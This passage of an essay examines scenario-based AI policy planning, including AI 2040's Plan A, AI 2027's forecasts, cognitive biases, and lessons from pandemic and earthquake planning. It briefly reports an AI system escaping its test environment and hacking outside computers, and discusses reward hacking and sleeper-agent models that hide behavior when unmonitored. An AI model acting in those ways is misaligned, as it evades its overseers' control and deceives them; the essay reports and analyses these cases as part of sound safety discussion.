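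An arms control specialist could have pointed out the need for verification without writing a story, but writing the story added a deadline. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare, so a deal in 2029 requires engineers to start by 2027 or 2028, before most politicians in the story have accepted that they need a deal.

Writing the story helped the team notice a missing technology, but not that the steps might be in the wrong order. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that one possible regret was that almost nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home should come first, because voters want it whatever China does, and because China is more likely to join a system that the United States already applies to itself. In August 2026 the team proposed several domestic measures, including a limit on the capability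 of models that companies may use to automate AI research. Hamamoto sees this shift as the biggest change in the team's thinking since publication.

### Comparing the plan with its rivals

The authors also wrote shorter stories about other choices the United States could make in 2029. Lifland estimated how each would turn out if someone attempted it, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. Hamamoto reports these figures:

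| Plan | What happens from 2029 | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses the time for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company gives up part of its lead for safety | 40% | 10–20% |
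| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors also considered Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. They think it might be even better than Plan A, but expect it would plausibly collapse within about a decade and leave researchers with less progress on alignment.

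An unlikely plan can be worth promoting if it is much better than what would otherwise happen. Suppose a campaign moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's figures, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by

0.10 × (0.72 − 0.25) = 0.047

or nearly five percentage points. This leaves out what else the campaign might cause. All the talk of rivalry with China might persuade a president to sabotage Chinese projects without slowing American ones, which the authors think would add new dangers to those of Plan D.

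After an OpenAI system escaped its test environment in July 2026 and hacked outside computers, Kokotajlo raised his odds of Plan A from 15% to 18% and cut his odds of Plan D from 30% to 20%. *AI 2040* doesn't depend on Plan A being likely, but these odds are relevant to how much a campaign for the plan could achieve.

### What other players add

A story's author makes every actor's decisions, and even a careful author may have the Chinese government make a certain choice because it suits the plot. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments and companies, and each pursues the interests of their role, so the person playing China has no reason to help the American plan. The AI Futures Project says its own exercise is useful partly because the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. According to its *About Us* page, the project will also run the exercise for other groups.

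Kokotajlo considers a war game a stricter test than a written scenario because one player's job is to break the plan. He gave Lawfare the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. When Japanese commanders war-gamed their attack beforehand, the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese force from the north and wrecked it. The commanders dismissed the result because they believed the real Americans did not know they were coming, but the Americans did know and did much the same thing in the battle.

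The game had shown that the plan depended on surprise, but the commanders rejected the warning because they assumed the attack would be a surprise. People testing an AI plan could make the same mistake. If the player running a Chinese company hides a data center and ruins the deal, an organizer who is sure that inspectors would have found it may overrule the move. It would be better to ask what the inspectors would need in order to find it.

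An exercise is better at revealing an overlooked move than at showing how likely that move is, because each game follows only one course of events. An American policy researcher playing China's leader also brings American ideas about what that leader wants. If the players all work in AI safety, they may agree too readily that superintelligence is near. Inviting people who doubt this, or who have worked in the governments concerned, would make the exercise a harder test of the plan.

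### Objections from politics

One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* thought the question about equilibrium made little sense for governments whose leaders act on whim. The reader pointed to American tariffs and incoherent controls on chip exports. If China's leader mocked the American president on television, American policy might change enormously even though the two countries' interests would be much the same.

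The method allows for irrational behavior if the writer explains it. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because some parts of Plan A work only if leaders weigh the consequences of their actions. For example, the threat to destroy data centers relies on a president's fear of losing their own, so it might not deter one who is angry or badly advised. One way to test this would be to write a version in which one leader breaks the deal for no strategic reason.

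thezvi quotes a critic, Kyle Corbitt, who could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in their country, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily seize them. Others doubt that China would sign a deal that kept it permanently behind, or that the United States would sign one without that condition. thezvi replies that many peace agreements looked impossible until the pressure became great enough. That shows such a deal could happen, but a planner still wouldn't know what terms both sides would accept.

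Another reader, commenting on the announcement of *AI 2040*, said the plan assumed a political consensus without stating it. By 2028, the politicians in the story believe that companies are racing toward superintelligence and that AI policy can't be separated from relations with China. The reader argued that most politicians today see AI and China as unrelated subjects, and asked for the plan to at least list such assumptions.

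Defenders of the plan expect a crisis to change minds. thezvi recalls that in January 2020 almost nobody would have believed that governments were about to order lockdowns and hand out trillions of dollars. Alexander cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that political change happens in crises, when people adopt whatever plausible ideas are ready. This is a good argument for having Plan A written down. But a frightened government may adopt a different plan, and the story gives little reason to expect it to choose Plan A.

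Nationalization is one obvious alternative. The same reader noted that by 2028 in the story, AI is unpopular and presidential candidates are competing to offer dramatic solutions. Taking over the AI companies would be simpler to explain than an inspection treaty, and the reader believed existing law, including the Defense Production Act, would allow it. The reader also doubted that a government convinced of the danger would leave superintelligence in private hands while negotiating with China.

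The authors do give state control some attention. In their story about Plan B, Hamamoto reports, the government merges the leading American projects into one that the president ultimately controls. Kokotajlo also gives the risk of nationalization as a reason to spread advanced AI across several countries, since otherwise one government could seize all of it. But in Plan B, state control is part of a struggle against China. The plan should have a separate branch in which a president nationalizes the companies and then seeks a deal. This could make the treaty easier to enforce, but it could also concentrate power that the authors want to disperse.

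### Why one good story isn't enough

A recommendation written as a story mixes hopes with predictions. Richard Ngo, who helped the team improve drafts of Plan A, complained that readers can't easily tell which events they should try to bring about and which are there for realism. In response, the authors pointed to a supplement that separates the two. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is and that the plan was still the best available.

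Readers may also attack details that the plan doesn't need. In the story, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, which the economic commentator James Pethokoukis compared to science fantasy. thezvi thinks the growth forecast is too optimistic but that the recommendations would still hold if growth were much slower. The plan does need reliable verification, because without it neither government could trust the deal. The AI Futures Project admits that a story doesn't show which details the plan depends on or how confident the authors are in each. For example, the plot can't have the government nationalize AI "with 38% probability"; it has to either happen or not.

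The project also accepts that a plausible story of success doesn't make a policy good. It compares the story to the blueprint a building firm submits when bidding for a contract. Nobody should hire a firm just because it has a blueprint, but asking for one makes it easier to reject unrealistic bids.

Some invented numbers show why failing this test says more than passing it. Suppose half of all plans are good, and that planners can write a convincing success story for 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. The chance that a plan is good if it passes is

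0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%

and the chance that it is good if it fails is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%

Passing the test raises the chance that a plan is good only slightly above the original 50%, because a skilled writer can make many bad plans look workable. Asking hostile players to attack the plan would let fewer bad plans pass. If only 20% of bad plans passed, the chance that a passing plan was good would rise to about 83%.

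*AI 2040* also asks critics to compare Plan A with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy," as *What Plan A Cannot Verify* recounts. Its biggest worry is that a harmful AI design could get past all the safeguards, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, but it considers the present course worse. Comparing Plan A with real alternatives is reasonable, provided that they get stories as careful as Plan A's. *AI 2040* gives Plan A most of 90 pages and its rivals only short sketches, so a supporter of domestic regulation or a complete halt could fairly ask to write the competing version.

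## How a detailed path distorts judgement of likelihood

A skilled writer can make an unlikely future look likely, just as they can make a bad plan look workable. Each detail added to a reference path can only lower the chance that the whole path will happen, but it also makes the path easier to believe. Psychologists have measured this effect in students and professional forecasters. It also appeared in the public response to *AI 2027*, when many readers mistook a date that its authors thought fairly unlikely for a confident prediction.

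### Why details make a story convincing

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman named Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

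Professional forecasters have also judged a detailed event more likely than a broader event that includes it. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations, and gave 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times as high, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break. Each analyst saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. People who read a single AI scenario likewise have no less detailed version to compare it with.

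Kahneman and Tversky had offered an explanation a year earlier, which they called the *simulation heuristic*. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a course of events that leads to it. Kahneman and Tversky warned that this favors an event with one plausible story behind it over an event that could happen in many different ways, each unlikely. For example, a company might lose control of an AI system through any of many mundane mistakes, and a planner could easily judge all of them together to be less likely than a single coup described in detail.

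Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter's victory thought it more likely than those who imagined Ford's, though neither group had learned anything about the election (Carroll 1978). The effect can reverse when the outcome is hard to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease. When its symptoms were vague and hard to picture, students who tried to imagine having it thought they were less likely to catch it than students who only read about it. Planners will therefore tend to overrate paths that are easy to picture, which is a reason for caution about Karnofsky's preference for such paths.

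Dividing an outcome into parts has a similar effect. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked people for the chance that a randomly chosen American death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and their averages came to

22% + 18% + 33% = 73%

Expertise gives little protection against this effect. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists how likely various futures for Canada were, including the secession of Quebec, and then having them think through more detailed versions of each. They raised their estimates for so many of these futures that the probabilities added up to well over 100%, although only one could happen. The more open-minded experts, who forecast better in the rest of Tetlock's research, inflated their estimates the most, because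 they could find something plausible in almost any story.

### Whether scenario exercises reduce overconfidence

Scenario planners reply that most people are too sure of one future, and that a weakness for vivid stories can help them take other futures seriously. Paul Schoemaker (1993) made this argument and tested it on business students, who gave ranges that they expected to contain the true values of uncertain quantities. After the students worked through several scenarios, their ranges tended to widen. This was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually much too narrow.

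Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) asked experts in freight transportation to judge long-term investments before and after considering them in scenarios. Using several scenarios did not reliably make the experts less confident. A single scenario raised or lowered their opinion of an investment depending on how well it did in that scenario. After several scenarios, however, they tended to prefer investments that left them more flexibility.

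Neither experiment was about AI, but both suggest that planners are most likely to overestimate the likelihood of the reference path when it is the only one they are working on. If imagining one path in detail makes its outcome seem more likely, planners also need to work through at least one path that leads to a different outcome.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* believed

When *AI 2027* appeared, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast. Lifland told AXRP that everyone on the team saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year. Both descriptions can be true, as an invented forecast shows.

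| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

The most likely year, or *mode*, is 2027. The *median*, the year when the running total passes 50%, is 2030. Someone with this forecast could honestly write a story set in 2027 while thinking there was a 77% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of that year.

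Journalists often confused the mode with the median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that articles in *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and elsewhere compared the old mode with a new median. On the invented forecast, that comparison would show a three-year delay even if the forecaster hadn't changed their mind. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Some articles also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed them by default. A headline in *Inc.* said Kokotajlo had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but in the story that happens in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

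*AI 2027* made these mistakes easier by putting a year in its title. Lifland told AXRP that the title helped focus readers on the date, more than the team had expected. Lifland was also disappointed that few good alternative scenarios followed, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. Most readers therefore had one vivid path in mind and nothing comparable to weigh it against.

Lifland said in the same interview that Kokotajlo still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. At those odds, preparing for AGI by then is well justified, even though it probably won't have arrived.

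### The model behind the date

*AI 2027* came with numerical forecasts, and a critic who writes as titotal, a computational physicist, examined the one for when AI would become a superhuman programmer. Part of this model extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The authors gave a weight of about 40% to a curve on which that length first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is

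4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length within 45 months, no matter what it can do at the start. When one reader changed the model's starting point from tasks of 15 minutes to tasks of 15 nanoseconds, its most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026. The model also used the same 10% figure in every simulation, although the result depends heavily on it.

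A curve like this could still be a fair approximation over a few years, but titotal found little evidence for this particular shape because many other curves would also fit a recent speedup.

Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model, but rejected titotal's arguments that such forecasting has little value. Lifland's median forecast for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. That two-year shift is small compared with Lifland's uncertainty, which spans decades.

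The model's existence may have misled readers more than its errors did. Lifland explained that the date forecasts mainly set out the authors' reasoning. The story's dates did not come from these forecasts and would have taken a lot of work to change later. Anyone who thought a separate calculation had confirmed the story was counting the same opinions twice.

### A story without shocks

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the AI 2027 scenario and shares much of its outlook, but calls it "unrealistically smooth". The scenario was built by choosing the most likely next step each time. That step is almost never a war or a financial scandal, even though some such event is quite likely over several years.

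Lifland gave AXRP a similar example. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every month, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

The omission also makes the date too early. The reviewer pointed out that some surprises, such as a hardware breakthrough, speed AI up, but others, such as firm regulation or a war over Taiwan, can slow it down by more. Psychologists call this mistake the *planning fallacy*, and people also make it when they renovate a house and imagine each stage going to plan. The reviewer thought people were most likely to lose control of AI in 2027 or 2028, but put the median around 2030 or 2031. The reviewer also predicted that people would later dismiss the scenario as too fast because it left out whichever unlikely event had happened.

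Adding shocks to the story only partly solves the problem. A story that includes a blockade of Taiwan better reflects how turbulent the world is, but that particular blockade will probably never happen. Lifland thought the team should probably have included more extraordinary events, though critics would then have attacked each one as far-fetched. Planners have an easier task because they can ask whether each measure would still work after a year's delay or a sudden change of government, without guessing which shock will occur.

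### Whether probabilities would help

Stating probabilities prominently might have prevented some of the confusion over *AI 2027*. Writers in other fields, including climate science, disagree about whether scenarios should carry probabilities at all. But without a clear probability, a forecast is hard to judge afterwards. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that this would prove clearly wrong by the middle of 2027, and pointed out that Anthropic had left its probability unclear. Some of the company's statements, but not all, suggested more than 50%. If the forecast fails, nobody will know how much to hold it against Anthropic, because a failure counts far more against a forecast made at 90% than against one made at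 30%.

Probability estimates about AGI rest on judgment that has no track record to check. Sarma and colleagues stress that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet reached its predicted date. In an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were asked. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The survey with a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task had a median of 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two sound much alike.

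Estimates of when AGI will arrive have also changed a lot. The median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. *AI 2027*'s two leading authors have changed their estimates nearly as much, according to the AI Futures Project's dated record.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
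| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The gap between them shrank from 31 years to three by the time *AI 2027* appeared. Lifland thinks one of these changes, from 2038 to 2035, came at least partly from spending time around people who expected AGI soon. Those people may be right, but their agreement isn't independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

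Forecasts of nearer events can at least be scored. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of these problems. The programmers and mathematicians who maintain Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from what happened, so that lower is better. The two groups score

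(1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

One event can't show who forecasts better in general, but a larger set of forecasts gave a similar result. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and the superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, but it scored 94% by September.

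This is consistent with the psychology, which suggests that vivid stories make people expect too much, because the experiments are about particular stories and Todd scored general measures such as revenue and test results. Someone can believe too firmly in one chain of events and still underestimate how fast AI is improving. A planner who corrects for a vivid path by moving every date later might therefore be making a second mistake. It would be better to estimate, without rereading the story, the probabilities of the few features that the measures depend on, such as whether AI does most of a company's research by 2028.

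Even a good probability estimate may not help someone decide. Sarma and colleagues note that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the expected dates would change if governments invested more or reached an agreement.

### Separating storytellers from underwriters

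If writing a story makes its author believe it, someone else should judge how likely the story is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the work this way to help insurers and governments estimate the risk of AI disasters that have never happened and that analysts may not have imagined.

This approach is modeled on an American program for terrorism insurance. The program once asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium had exploded at a particular corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It specified the wind direction and the contaminated area, and asked each insurer to estimate its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical expenses. Nothing like this had ever happened, but the details gave insurers enough to estimate what it would cost them.

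For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe and send it to underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate how often to expect such an event and how much damage it would do. The agency would add their figures to those for disasters that have already happened, publish the story and the new total, and start on another story.

The expected yearly loss from one kind of disaster is its yearly frequency multiplied by its average cost. If underwriters expect an attack once in 200 years and a loss of $40 billion, then

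1/200 × $40 billion = $200 million a year

If analysts who rely on past disasters think of this attack unprompted only a quarter of the time, their estimates will be too low by an average of $150 million a year.

The separation matters most for frightening stories. An agency might write about a disaster so terrible that even a small probability would persuade a regulator to ban or delay AI. If the agency also chose the probability, its fear could determine the policy. Separate underwriters can judge the same story extremely unlikely. But Carpenter and colleagues show that the separation works only if the underwriters are more skeptical than the storytellers. If they are just as anxious, the exercise could lead to a ban that analysts who never heard the story would have avoided.

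In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, reading one sentence of the story about Poland was enough to raise analysts' estimates, even though the analysts had not written it. Underwriters who receive several pages may be just as susceptible. The agency could ask one group to judge the probability of the bare outcome, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people, and another group to judge the full story. If the second group gives the higher probability, the detail has misled some of its members.

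Adding up the risks from each story can also mislead, because the sum is valid only if the stories describe separate events. Two stories about biological weapons might describe much the same event. Tetlock's experts reached totals above 100% by accepting too many detailed futures, and a long series of disaster stories could inflate the total risk in a similar way. Nobody can check the total against experience until a disaster happens. *Dark Speculation* supports its proposal with a mathematical model, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

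### When a story changes what happens

Publishing a scenario can also change how likely it is. A scenario that warns about the dangers of an AI race could intensify that race. An American official who reads that a Chinese company is two months behind may decide to speed up American AI, and a Chinese official who reads the same scenario may decide to speed up Chinese AI.

Forecasts have had this effect before. Moore's Law began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. According to Sarma and colleagues, the industry then adopted it as a planning target because companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Stories about AI risk also appear to influence funding. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, links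 such narratives to OpenAI grants for work on controlling superhuman AI and to $336 million from the funder Open Philanthropy for safety research.

That money went to safety, however, so it is weak evidence that *AI 2027* encouraged a race. The race was already under way in February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, when the largest technology companies were planning to spend more than $300 billion that year, mostly on AI. Their own forecasts probably matter more than a nonprofit's story, because the companies that predict AGI soonest often invest the most. A shared expectation can also help governments and researchers prepare in time. And if a forecast persuades governments to slow down, it will look wrong even though the warning worked.

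A company or ministry can avoid influencing its rivals by keeping its reference path private. But it would then lose the kind of outside criticism that exposed the errors in the *AI 2027* model.

Some readers worry that a language model trained on many internet stories about superintelligent AI turning on people might come to behave that way. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project accepts that this can happen but thinks it requires unusual conditions: the stories would have to be extremely prominent in the training, and the developer would have to do little afterward to correct the model's behavior. The post cites an experiment on *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Some of the tendency survived later training that taught the model only how to format its answers, but the AI Futures Project reports that every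 kind of later training that addressed the model's behavior reduced it sharply.

This is reassuring about behavior that developers can see and correct, but less so about a model that misbehaves only when it detects no monitoring. In Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study, standard safety training did not reliably remove hidden behavior. Developers could reduce the risk with little effort by leaving such stories out of the training data, whether or not the stories do harm.

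## What happened when other fields planned from one scenario

No AI scenario has played out in full yet, so nobody can say how well a plan based on one would work. Other fields have a longer record, and events have tested some of their work. Governments have planned for pandemics, earthquakes and terrorist attacks from a few fixed scenarios, and climate researchers have relied heavily on a single pathway for greenhouse gases.

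### Pandemics: the plan for influenza

From 2008 until COVID-19 arrived, the British government's public risk register ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious risk apart from deliberate attacks, according to the National Audit Office's *The government’s preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). Officials put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year because the twentieth century had seen three. At that rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is

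1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

The ranking was reasonable. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the pandemic, accepts that flu was the greatest threat of its kind and still is. But she also concluded in her *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

The trouble began with how officials described each risk. They wrote one "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, meaning a version of the event that was severe but still plausible. A single scenario made it easier to write detailed emergency plans. For infectious disease there were two, and in 2019 they looked like this:

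| | Pandemic influenza | New infectious disease other than flu |
|---|---|---|
| People who fall ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed about one in ten people known to have it but infected only about 8,000 people worldwide. COVID-19 fell in the wide gap between the two scenarios. It had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, even with lockdowns and vaccines.

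The scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about whether an outbreak could be controlled. The government's 2011 flu strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so it aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths, possibly within 15 weeks. The SARS scenario assumed that health workers would end the outbreak by tracing the contacts of a few thousand patients. As a result, nobody built a system that could test, trace and isolate people on the scale of a pandemic. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 struck, told the inquiry that giving up on prevention was a bigger error than expecting flu instead of a coronavirus. Hancock had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months and had reason to blame an approach he inherited, but Hallett reached much the same view of it.

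The National Audit Office confirms that the government had no specific plan for a disease that people without symptoms could spread and that killed a smaller share of patients than Ebola or MERS, another coronavirus. Mengesha and colleagues write that flu planning failed to anticipate such spread, but this usual explanation is incomplete, because flu also infects many people who never feel ill. Hallett lists widespread infection without symptoms as a feature of the flu pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, though not of SARS. A flu planner could know this and not act on it, because the plan didn't try to stop the spread. Infection without symptoms matters most to people trying to contain a disease, and British containment plans were based on SARS.

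South Korea also based its preparations on one disease, with better results. After MERS spread through its hospitals in 2015, it changed its laws to speed up approval of new laboratory tests, and it expanded contact tracing. Both helped in early 2020. Preparing for one disease was therefore not a mistake in itself. It mattered more that South Korea had practiced containing an outbreak, whereas Britain had practiced coping with one.

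Other British failures had little to do with the choice of scenario and would probably have weakened a plan for a coronavirus too. In early 2020 a government review judged that 82% of pandemic plans could not meet the demands of a real incident. Only 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully covered what to do if suppliers or partners failed, although a 2007 flu exercise had led to warnings that organizations should coordinate their plans with partners. The office in charge of emergencies had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Nobody had updated the 2011 strategy, so it contained no lessons from MERS or from the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016.

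Some of the flu planning helped with COVID-19. The National Audit Office reports that the government drew on its stockpile of protective equipment and based the Coronavirus Act on a draft pandemic flu law prepared after a 2016 exercise. Both were useful because hospital staff need protection and ministers need emergency powers in any severe respiratory pandemic. The flu strategy itself did not suit COVID-19, and ministers abandoned it almost at once. They then had to improvise lockdowns, wage support and help for people at high risk, for which they had no detailed plans.

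Hallett recommended that governments stop relying on single worst cases and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, including milder ones. They should ask how to prevent an emergency as well as how to manage it. They should also consider how one crisis sets off another, whom it would hurt most, and what the country could do about it. Likelihood should count for less in setting priorities, because rare events can do immense harm and their probabilities are hard to estimate. In 2010, an earlier review by Deirdre Hine had warned that people might read a reasonable worst case as a prediction.

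The main argument against planning from a wider range of scenarios is the work it takes. Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergencies office before the pandemic, told the inquiry that her office didn't have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, suggested preparing capabilities that are useful against many diseases, such as testing, because nobody can have a specific response ready for every disease. Planners can use several rough scenarios to choose these capabilities without writing a full plan for each scenario.

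Britain has now adopted much of this. A new strategy, set out in the UK government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), calls for equipment, skilled people and infrastructure that can adapt to diseases spread through the air, food and water, touch, blood or sex, and carriers such as mosquitoes. A national exercise in 2025 deliberately used a scenario unlike earlier pandemics. The risk register still includes a reasonable worst case of 840,000 deaths from a respiratory disease. The Cabinet Office defends this by saying that such a disease is the most likely cause of the next pandemic and that it plans for the other routes too. One demanding scenario can still help officials decide, for instance, how many hospital beds to keep in reserve, provided they don't base all their other plans on it.

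### Earthquakes: one magnitude 7.8 shock

*The ShakeOut Scenario* (Jones, Bernknopf and colleagues, 2008), by the US Geological Survey and its partners, estimated what a single large earthquake would do to southern California. The scenario was a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the southern San Andreas Fault at 10 a.m. on November 13, 2008. Geologists chose the earthquake's details partly from the strain stored along the fault. The team modeled the shaking in each place, then used 13 special studies and six expert panels to estimate the damage to buildings, roads, pipes and power lines, and from that the effects on people and the economy.

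The first version of the ShakeOut earthquake scenario estimated about 1,800 deaths and $213 billion in losses, and NEHRP's *A Hypothetical Disaster Comes to Life* (2008) adds 50,000 injuries. A later version, *The ShakeOut scenario* (Porter, Jones and colleagues, 2011), lowered the loss estimate to $191 billion. Fire accounted for $87 billion of that, or about 46%. Shaking damage to buildings and their contents accounted for $46 billion, and businesses lost another $24 billion because they had no water. Someone who thought of an earthquake mainly as a threat to buildings from shaking would have missed most of these losses.

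According to the Natural Hazards Center's *Shakeout Scenario Supplementary Reports*, the scenario provided the framework for Golden Guardian '08, California's largest earthquake drill. Millions of Californians also practiced dropping to the floor and taking cover in a public drill, which became an annual event and spread to other states and countries.

Building rules took longer to change. In 2014 the mayor of Los Angeles asked Lucile Jones, who had led the ShakeOut work, to advise the city on earthquake safety. The following year the city ordered owners to strengthen about 13,500 wooden buildings with weak ground floors, usually within seven years, and about 1,500 older concrete buildings within 25. The scenario was only part of the reason, since the Northridge earthquake of 1994 had already killed 16 people in one apartment complex with a weak ground floor. But ShakeOut gave the city an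 estimate of what a larger earthquake would cost.

Using one specific event was helpful here because so many organizations had to plan for it. USGS counted nearly 200 partners besides the main scientific bodies. A water company could see which of its pipes crossed the fault, then learn that its repair crews would need roads the same earthquake had blocked. A hospital could ask how long it would be without water. If each organization had imagined its own "major earthquake", their answers would not have been compatible. The time of day also mattered, because at 10 a.m. most children are at school and many adults are at work.

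Jones and colleagues said that this earthquake might never happen and that the next damaging one could easily be on another fault. That did little harm to the plan, because most of the measures, such as strengthening buildings, would help whichever fault moved. The team also had good evidence that such measures work. It said its estimates of deaths and losses would have been higher if buildings and highways had not already been strengthened.

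ShakeOut has so far succeeded in getting people to prepare, but nobody knows how many lives the preparations will save, because the southern San Andreas has not had an earthquake of this size since 2008. A magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Ridgecrest in 2019 barely tested them because it struck a thinly populated desert.

### Security: fifteen scenarios and one kind of enemy

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the White House had officials write 15 National Planning Scenarios to guide preparations for disasters. The Department of Homeland Security worked out what tasks each scenario would require, then what capabilities communities would need to perform them, which led to the Target Capabilities List of 2007. Twelve of the scenarios were about terrorism, including a nuclear bomb in a city and the release of anthrax. The other three were a flu pandemic, a major earthquake and a major hurricane.

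Mengesha and colleagues argue that this mix skewed the list toward terrorism. For example, if planners rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help, one that helps only against terrorists can score up to 80% (12 of 15 scenarios), while one that helps only in natural disasters can score at most 20% (3 of 15). This gives terrorism four times the weight of natural disasters, even though nobody decided it was four times as important. If planners instead gave the two groups equal weight, each capability could score up to 50%. A ranking isn't neutral just because its scenarios are unweighted, since the choice of scenarios already sets the weights.

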